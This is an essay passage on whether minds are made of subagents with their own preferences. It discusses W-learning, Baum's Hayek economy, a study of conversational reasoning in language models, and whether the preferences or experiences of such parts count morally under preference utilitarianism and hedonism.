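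Humphrys concludes that selfish parts are more likely to maximise their combined rewards. He hadn't tested the obvious alternative of adding up all the parts' values for each action and choosing the highest total. He expected that rule to let a majority override a part facing a permanent loss, though a large enough loss would still change the total.

### Are the negotiations worth it?

Joanna Bryson, in *Where Should Complexity Go?*, doubts that the parts of one machine should negotiate at all. She argues that negotiation has to finish before the robot needs to act, and that designing it has to be less work than writing down priorities. Humphrys's robot meets the first condition, since its parts settled each contest in an average of 2.3 rounds and could never need more than nine. The second is harder to meet, because when parts do different jobs, somebody has to make their bids comparable,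 as Humphrys did with his search. Bryson thinks this is about as much work as setting priorities. She knew of only one system of this kind, by Pattie Maes, that anyone but its developers used.

A later experiment shows that dividing a mind into parts doesn't guarantee success. In *Reuse and arbitration in diverse Societies of Mind*, O'Leary built a society of five parts to control a simulated animal that had to find food, avoid predators and live long enough to mate. In a world where food was scarce, the animal mated 4.2 times on average, compared with 8.2 under a program of Bryson's that uses a hierarchy of priorities. O'Leary's parts reported how long they could wait but didn't bid, so the result is evidence against this way of dividing up a mind, not against bidding.

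### An economy of idiots

In W-learning, the winner gives nothing up, but the computer scientist John Holland had already designed "classifier systems" in which the winner pays. These systems consist of many simple rules that bid for the chance to act. In Holland's method, the bucket brigade, a rule that acts pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it and set up its opportunity. A rule that collects a reward can bid more next time, so over many attempts the money passes back to the rules that began the chain.

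Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, report that classifier systems never produced long chains of rules that solved interesting problems. Their own program, Hayek, is a stricter economy in which each rule is a small computer program with some money. In every auction, each rule simulates its action and calculates a number for the resulting situation. It bids that number, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and keeps both any reward from the world and the next winner's payment.

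Suppose that copying a stack of blocks earns a reward of 10, and that three rules do it in turn.

| Rule | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears away wrong blocks | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stacks the right blocks | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Announces that the stack is finished | 8 | 10 | 2 |

The payments between these rules cancel out, so their combined profit is the reward minus the 2 that the first rule paid. The first rule profits even though the reward comes only after two more rules have acted. A rule like Minsky's Wrecker would have to pay more than 8 for control of the finished stack, and might get only 2 after knocking it down.

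In Baum's program Hayek, rules that grow rich create altered copies of themselves, give them starting capital and take a share of their profits. Hayek deletes any rule whose wealth falls below its starting capital. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum writes that the prices come to estimate future reward, select which rule acts next, and keep out newcomers that are no better than their direct competitors.

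Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a much harder version of Builder's job. The program must copy a stack of coloured blocks, moving one block at a time and using only three other stacks. It gets no reward for partial progress. Hayek started from random programs and trained on larger and larger stacks. It eventually solved nearly all problems with 100 blocks and, in its best run, nearly 90% of those with 200. The other learning methods they tried solved problems with at most eight blocks.

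The programmers helped Hayek by supplying an instruction that counts how many blocks at the bottom of the new stack are correct. Without this instruction, Hayek evolved an approximation of it and solved problems of about 50 blocks. Hayek also solved 15 puzzles from a commercial game about moving cars out of a traffic jam, but it never solved more than about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube.

The successful economies contained a thousand or more rules, mostly of the three types in the table. Their bids came to roughly

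A × (number of correct blocks) + B,

with A and B almost constant for each rule. If A is 1, a stacker with a B of 0 that would bring the number of correct blocks to six bids 6, and beats a similar one that would reach only five. A rule doesn't need to plan the whole stack or know which rule will act next. It does need an accurate simulation of its own actions, which the system provides, so the rules are simple partly because they don't have to work out what happens when a block moves.

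Baum and Durdanovic argue that the economy works because a rule can get rich only by increasing what the whole system earns from the world. This requires three conditions, which they tested by violating them: everything has an owner, all sales are voluntary, and payments neither create nor destroy money.

- When rules could create money, they evolved to do that instead of solving problems.
- When too much money leaked out, the economy collapsed into essentially random rules.
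- When a rule's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks. With bids of 8 and 2, for example, the lower bidder would win a fifth of the time, so an owner could no longer refuse a bad offer by outbidding it.

Holland's systems did not meet the first condition, because many rules could be active at once and share a reward. A rule could therefore gain by being active when a reward arrived, even if it did harm.

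Unlike Hunger, Hayek's rules have money to lose, and a rule that kept making losing trades would soon disappear. But each rule has only one program to run and one number to offer, so it doesn't choose among actions, and it never compares having more money with having less. The only comparison is the auction's, between the rules' offers. Humphrys's parts rank their actions but have nothing to spend. Minsky's mental marketplace seems to need parts that weigh what they would get against what they would pay, and neither system quite has them.

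### Drives that wear off

Even simpler parts can produce behaviour that looks planned. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a simulation in which a figure moves around a flat surface with three green circles and a red one. Three drives pull it towards the green circles, and a fourth pushes it away from the red one. At each step the program compares ten random moves and makes the one that gets the highest score from any single drive.

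When the figure reaches a green circle, the drive towards it is satisfied and another takes over. The satisfaction gradually wears off, so the figure keeps going round the three circles, occasionally doubling back. If the push from the red circle is strong enough, the figure never visits the green circle near it, and an observer might think it had lost interest in that circle, although the drive towards it is as strong as ever.

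This works only if the program picks a single winning drive. When it added the drives' scores together instead, the figure reached a spot where every small step scored worse, and stayed there. This result doesn't count against adding up values in general, because these drives judge only the next step, whereas Humphrys's parts learn values that include later rewards.

The figure's ranking of places changes as its drives are satisfied and recover, and the post concludes that a model of its preferences over time has to include each drive. The model does have to include how satisfied each drive is, but a single formula could take those levels as inputs and return the highest-scoring place. The figure would then move in exactly the same way, so we know that it has four drives from its program rather than from its movement.

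### Could training produce parts unasked?

Programmers don't write most of the structure inside a modern neural network. Training adjusts its connections until it performs well, so it might end up with parts that nobody designed. *Selection processes for subagents*, which calls itself a set of rough thoughts, suggests five reasons why this might happen:

- Speed. An animal that spots a predator may have to prepare to fight and to flee at the same time, and choose once it can see how strong the predator is. Separate parts could do the preparation in parallel.
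- Simplicity. Training may find several small circuits and a switch more easily than one large circuit that handles every goal.
- Prediction. A network that has to predict other agents may build models of them, and these might begin to influence its own choices.
- Changing demands. If the need for food is constant but danger comes and goes, separate systems can adapt separately, and damage to one needn't ruin the other.
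- Criticism. A system may do better if one part looks for mistakes in another's work.

Most of these arguments support specialised parts better than they support parts with preferences. Fighting and fleeing could be two prepared sequences of movements, neither of which ranks anything. The post itself says that the argument from speed works only if preparing each response requires something like an agent. The argument from prediction comes closest to supporting parts with preferences, because an accurate model of someone with preferences must represent those preferences. But a chess player can work out what an opponent wants without wanting it too.

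A comment below the post offers a different explanation. A future state of the world is too complicated to think about all at once, so people attend to one aspect at a time. Someone may find a holiday attractive when they think of the beach and unpleasant when they think of the flight. A single valuer whose attention shifts could therefore produce what people naturally describe as a conflict between subagents.

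### Voices in a chain of reasoning

Some recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. They connect their results with Minsky's theory and argue that the two reason well partly because they simulate a discussion.

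Another language model checked each text for questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, clashes between perspectives and reconciliations, and counted the perspectives. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions and answers about 35 percentage points more often than that of a comparable ordinary model, and changes of perspective about 21 points more often. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed review, estimates from the published graph that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per text and the ordinary models 1.4.

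In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge found seven perspectives in its reasoning, including one that suggested new wordings and one that objected when a suggestion changed the meaning.

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). But each debate had between two and eight speakers, so the test doesn't show that the judge can tell two people arguing from one person who has second thoughts and writes "Wait, that can't be right."

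Kim and colleagues also intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 (one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, its reasoning became more like a conversation, and it checked its work more often. The review points out that the conversational style and the higher accuracy could be separate effects of some unknown process. A model that often stops in surprise might do better because it notices more mistakes, though Kim and colleagues estimate that extra checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the improvement.

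Their training experiments bear more directly on whether parts can appear without being asked for. They rewarded a small model for correct answers and the right format, but not for writing dialogue. According to the review, its accuracy rose from about 0% to 58%, and its reasoning became much more conversational. They first trained other copies of the model on worked examples, written as either dialogue or monologue. After 40 steps of reward training, the copy trained on dialogue was right 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the copy trained on monologue and 6% for the copy trained on neither. The first two eventually reached almost the same accuracy, although in a second model the gap remained.

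This is good evidence that training for accuracy can encourage a conversational style of reasoning, as we would expect if the argument from criticism is right, but it is much weaker evidence that the models have separate parts. They had already learned from huge amounts of human writing, including many arguments, and a novelist can write a quarrel between seven characters without having seven parts that disagree. The voices are also unlike Minsky's agencies, which share no common language and mostly exploit one another without understanding.

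A voice that objects to a change of meaning has a role in the discussion, but to have a preference it must rank some options above others. A lasting part would also need to keep much the same ranking from one problem to the next. Kim and colleagues measured how much the voices in a text differed in personality and expertise, but not how each voice ranked its options. Their judge also identified the voices separately for each text, so nothing connects the objector in one problem with an objector in another. Mazeika's finding that larger language models rank outcomes more consistently doesn't show that these voices have stable rankings, because it concerns the answers of whole models.

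Researchers could test this more directly by collecting the objecting voice's reactions to pairs of rewritten sentences across hundreds of problems, and checking whether a single ranking predicts those reactions better than the model's overall choices do. If it did, they could look for the internal activity that produces the voice and suppress it. This should also remove the concern for meaning if that concern belonged to a separate part, whereas a model that was only playing a character might raise the same objections in another voice.

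## Would the preferences of a part count morally?

If a part of a mind had a stable ranking of its own, would it be bad in itself to frustrate that part, whatever the effect on the whole? Preference utilitarians have to take this question seriously because they hold that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible overall. Rabinowicz and Österberg explain in *Value Based on Preferences* (1996) that preference utilitarians base intrinsic value on preferences and locate it in states connected with the satisfaction of wants. Preference utilitarians therefore need to know who has preferences. Harsanyi's weighted sum starts from a list of individuals and their utility functions, but the formula doesn't specify whether the list should include only Ana or also parts of her mind, such as Hunger and Sleep.

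### Goals as hypotheses about a pattern

Caspar Oesterheld, in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), tries to do without such a list. He imagines a world made only of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, with a fixed rule that determines what happens next. Nothing in this world is labelled as an agent. Any finite set of cells in particular states is a "structure", whether it is an animal, a piece of the animal's brain or a random patch of the grid.

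Oesterheld treats every possible utility function u as a hypothesis about a structure s, and uses Bayes' rule to find its probability:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

- P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals with shorter descriptions in some programming language.
- P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure.
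- P(s) makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The second term keeps out some silly goals, such as increasing disorder. Nearly everything increases disorder, so an agent who wanted more of it could choose almost any structure and would be unlikely to choose this one. A structure with no apparent purpose mostly gets a constant utility function, which values every possible history of the world equally and so never affects a decision. The welfare of a structure s is then the sum of P(u | s) × u(h) over all utility functions u, where h is the actual history. The moral value of the world is the total welfare of all structures at all times.

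A very small part shows how much depends on P(u). Suppose Hunger is a pattern of ten cells, each on or off, that makes a creature eat when its blood sugar is low. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and an agent who wanted nothing would be equally likely to choose any of them. An agent who wanted the creature to eat as often as possible would usually choose a pattern that triggered eating all the time, so this one fits that goal less well than it fits the goal of keeping blood sugar up. Language A can describe either goal in 5 bits more than it needs for "nothing", but language B needs 10 extra bits for blood sugar. (The numbers are invented.)

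| Goal | Chance of choosing this pattern | Probability, language A | Probability, language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/1,024 | 18.2% | 61.5% |
| Enough blood sugar | 1/8 | 72.7% | 7.7% |
| Frequent eating | 1/64 | 9.1% | 30.8% |

A glucose drip would keep the creature's blood sugar up without any eating. If a goal is worth 1 when it is met and 0 otherwise, and wanting nothing is always worth 0, Hunger's welfare on the drip would be 0.73 in language A and 0.08 in language B, even though Hunger and the drip are the same in both cases.

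Evidence from ten cells can favour any goal over "nothing" by at most 1,024 to 1, and a goal description ten bits longer cancels that advantage. A larger structure of a thousand cells could supply up to a thousand bits of evidence. So the simpler a part is, the more its supposed preferences depend on the language the theorist chooses to describe them.

Oesterheld accepts that the prior is ultimately subjective, and he leaves aside the problem of comparing utilities between choosers. His version treats a structure's possible goals as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to 1. He also mentions an alternative in which a structure could have several utility functions or none, as a patient can have several diseases or none. This alternative would suit a person with many parts. Nobody can compute the full sum even in principle, and Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial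 preferences might dominate it.

### Where one mind stops

The sum also includes overlapping structures. If the creature's brain has 100 cells, 2⁹⁰ structures contain all ten of Hunger's cells, and many of them might get some share of Hunger's goal.

Brian Tomasik's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (2015) describes this problem for minds in general. One of its examples is the China brain, a 1978 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Each citizen of China uses a radio to do the job of a small piece of a brain, so that together they reproduce the organisation of a human mind. If that organisation is enough for consciousness, the country has a mind, and its citizens still have theirs. We could count the citizens and then the country, but the country without one unimportant citizen would work almost as well, and it is unclear whether we should count this smaller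 group as another mind.

Tomasik considers several solutions and finds problems with all of them:

- Counting only the smallest minds leaves out the country, whose experiences differ from any citizen's. Counting only the largest leaves out the citizens.
- Counting every subset of the universe would mean counting about 2^(10⁸⁰) systems, if we take its roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms as the building blocks. One of these systems would consist of half of your brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet.
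- Counting only connected subsets still includes your body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of your forehead, and a vast number of similar combinations.
- We could describe a template for each kind of experience and count only the smallest systems that fit it. Tomasik finds this somewhat promising, but a short list of templates might miss minds unlike ours, and a long one could be as unmanageable as the list of subsets.

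For now he identifies the levels of organisation that stand out most, picks the most unified systems at each level, weights them by how sentient they seem, and adds them up. He calls this approach "hacky", since someone who noticed more levels would get a different total. Part of his difficulty comes from his view that every physical system is conscious to some degree. A theorist who rejects that view has far fewer candidates to consider, but still has to decide whether to count Hunger and Hunger minus one neuron separately.

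### Elections in the brain

In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay he began in 2006, Tomasik compares a decision to an election. Some neurons and groups of neurons push a tired person towards bed, others push towards replying to a comment online, and the larger coalition wins. Suppose the reply wins by 55% to 45%. We could count one weak preference of 10% for replying, or count the votes on each side separately and subtract, which gives the same 10%. Tomasik concludes that it generally shouldn't matter whether the brain adds up the votes or we do.

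This is right only if satisfaction and frustration have equal weight. If frustrating a preference is twice as bad as satisfying it is good, the separate votes come to 55 − 2 × 45 = −35, while the person's single preference still counts as +10. Tomasik describes himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who gives priority to preventing suffering, so he has reason to care which method we use. The two methods can also disagree if the brain doesn't add votes. Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, a conflict between Builder and Wrecker can lead the child to have a snack, which satisfies neither agent, and counting only the child's preference for the snack leaves out their losses.

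Tomasik discusses a case where a mind's overall preference misrepresents what its parts prefer. He imagines a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured, even though it finds torture agonising. Perhaps the pig's emotional centre sends the right message, but something reverses it on the way to the centre that controls action. In that case, Tomasik would give most weight to what the emotional centre felt.

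But the same reasoning could justify overruling ordinary people. Suppose your neurons would, on balance, accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, and you refuse. Tomasik feels intuitively that nobody should kick you, though he has some sympathy for the neurons that miss out on the rides. He adds that outsiders may judge your neurons' preferences less accurately than you do, and that a government with the power to overrule you could abuse it. These are good practical reasons for leaving people alone, but they don't show that the neurons' preferences have no moral weight.

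He gives a little moral weight even to much simpler things, such as thermostats. He suspects that it would be better to thwart ten million thermostats than to let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, he writes that we can see every subroutine as pursuing some goal, and that people differ from simpler subroutines only in degree. If so, even the simplest part of a mind would count. But this relies on the loose sense of "goal" in which, in Dennett's example, lightning wants to reach the ground, and a preference utilitarian could reasonably require more than that before counting something as a preference.

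### How many subjects in one skull?

A part would have a stronger moral claim if it had experiences. Minsky considers this possibility in *Overlapping Minds*, a section of the 1986 book. He denies that the smallest agencies have minds, just as two bricks don't make a wall. But he thinks the agencies for vision, language and movement may contain processes as intricate as conscious thought. Some may be more "conscious" than the person, in the sense that they keep fuller records of their own activity. A brain could then hold "a society of different minds", like tenants in a rooming house who know nothing of one another's lives.

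Having records of one's own activity doesn't obviously mean feeling anything. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine the stronger claim that brains contain subsystems with feelings that the person can't access or report. They wrote it for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, as part of a project on how to divide resources between species. The argument they consider has two premises:

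1. Some subsystems of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. A subsystem that would be conscious alone is still conscious as part of a larger conscious system.

The second premise extends what many people believe about the China brain, whose citizens stay conscious while they take part. The argument can have large consequences even for someone who thinks it is probably wrong. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million, so a human brain could contain roughly 400 subsystems the size of a chicken's brain. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.2 should expect

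0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × 1 ≈ 17

conscious subjects in a human head. Smaller subsystems give much larger totals. Some insects have about 10,000 neurons, and 8.6 million groups of that size would fit into a human brain. If we add a third assumption, that all of a brain's neurons divide into conscious groups of 10,000, and give each of the three a probability of 0.05, the expected number is about 1,076. At 0.2 each it is 68,801, compared with 177 for a chicken.

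These totals come almost entirely from the number of neurons. In the calculation that gives 1,076, the three assumptions have a joint probability of only 1 in 8,000, but multiplying that by 8.6 million still produces more than a thousand subjects.

Fischer and colleagues think the first premise has little support. Many scientific theories of consciousness identify brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience. They don't explain why there is experience at all, so finding similar activity in a group of neurons that can't report anything doesn't show that the group is conscious. Functionalists, who define mental states by their roles, can't rely on neuron counts either. A fruit fly's roughly 200,000 neurons are organised to keep the fly alive, while a group of 200,000 neurons in a human brain evolved to contribute a little to a person's behaviour and is very unlikely to be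 organised the same way. The extra neurons in a larger brain may instead give it sharper senses or finer categories.

Their objection is strongest against small groups. People can remain conscious after losing a whole cerebral hemisphere, which is good evidence for the first premise in the case of hemispheres. But a brain has only two, so the argument wouldn't produce thousands of subjects, and the second premise would still need a defence.

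Even if the argument succeeded, a conscious subsystem might have no good or bad feelings, or its feelings might not match the person's. The argument also wouldn't clearly favour people over animals. Fischer and colleagues cite estimates that corporate campaigns for chickens do 5,000 to 45,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if chicken and human welfare count equally. Even if the lowest figure is ten times too high, the campaigns would still have a 500 to 1 advantage, which is greater than the 400 to 1 advantage that neuron counts could give people. Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now, partly because someone could invent an equally speculative theory on which smaller brains feel more intensely.

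### What would exclude a part?

An agent such as Hunger might rank eating above drinking without feeling anything. A hedonist, who thinks that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, can then ignore its preferences. A preference utilitarian needs another reason to ignore them, because on most versions of the theory people's preferences can matter even if they never find out whether they were satisfied. Tomasik gives the example of reading a friend's private diary while she is in the shower. If that wrongs her even though she will never know, Hunger's preferences can't be excluded just because Hunger doesn't feel bad when they are frustrated. But the friend is conscious, and a preference utilitarian could count only the preferences of conscious beings, whether or not those beings feel their preferences being satisfied. Tomasik isn't sure about this restriction, and is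 inclined to care somewhat about intelligent aliens that pursue goals without consciousness.

Oesterheld's later paper, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), explores a theory between these two, in which an agent's welfare depends on whether it believes its preferences are satisfied. He replaces u(h) in his earlier formula with the value of u expected from the information stored in the agent. For example, Anna cares about the environment and has read a lot of bad news about it, so her welfare is low even if the news is false. This brings the theory closer to hedonism, but it doesn't exclude unconscious parts. A blood-sugar detector also stores information, so by this formula a faulty one that always registered "enough" would have high welfare even if the person were starving.

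Counting a part along with the whole may also count one interest twice. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last meal in a restaurant. Ana's wish has a strength of 10, of which Hunger supplies 6, and Ben's has a strength of 12. If we count Hunger separately, Ana's total rises to 16 and she gets the meal, only because somebody described her mind in more detail than Ben's. The extra count can also overturn Ana's own decisions. If her reasons for fasting have a strength of 8 against Hunger's 6, she decides to fast, but counting Hunger twice gives eating a strength of 12 and reverses the decision. Tomasik has a similar worry about companies, which could count once as agents and again through their employees.

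Whether this is double counting depends on the theory of welfare. For a preference utilitarian, it is double counting if Hunger's preference is already part of Ana's. A hedonist should count one pang if Ana and Hunger share it, and two if Hunger has a separate pang that Ana never feels. It also matters why satisfied preferences are good. Tomasik points out that if each satisfied preference adds value, we could improve the world by giving everyone the preference that 2 + 2 = 4. On that view, a contented mind with more parts would be worth more. If preferences matter only as reasons to bring about what is preferred, creating extra ones that the world already satisfies adds no value.

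Hunger's goal may instead matter only because of what it does for Ana. If a drug removed her appetite and she still ate well and enjoyed her life, it seems no one would have lost anything. This fits the theory that Ana's welfare consists in getting what she would want if she were well informed and had thought carefully. She would then probably want Hunger to succeed most of the time and her habit of drinking wine in the evening to fail.

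That theory still needs a reason to idealise Ana's preferences and not Hunger's. One plausible reason is that Hunger can't be informed or think carefully, and a Hunger that could would no longer be the same part. A hedonist couldn't use this reason to dismiss a conscious Hunger. If Hunger's frustration felt bad to it, that feeling would matter even if Ana never noticed it and her own life was going well.
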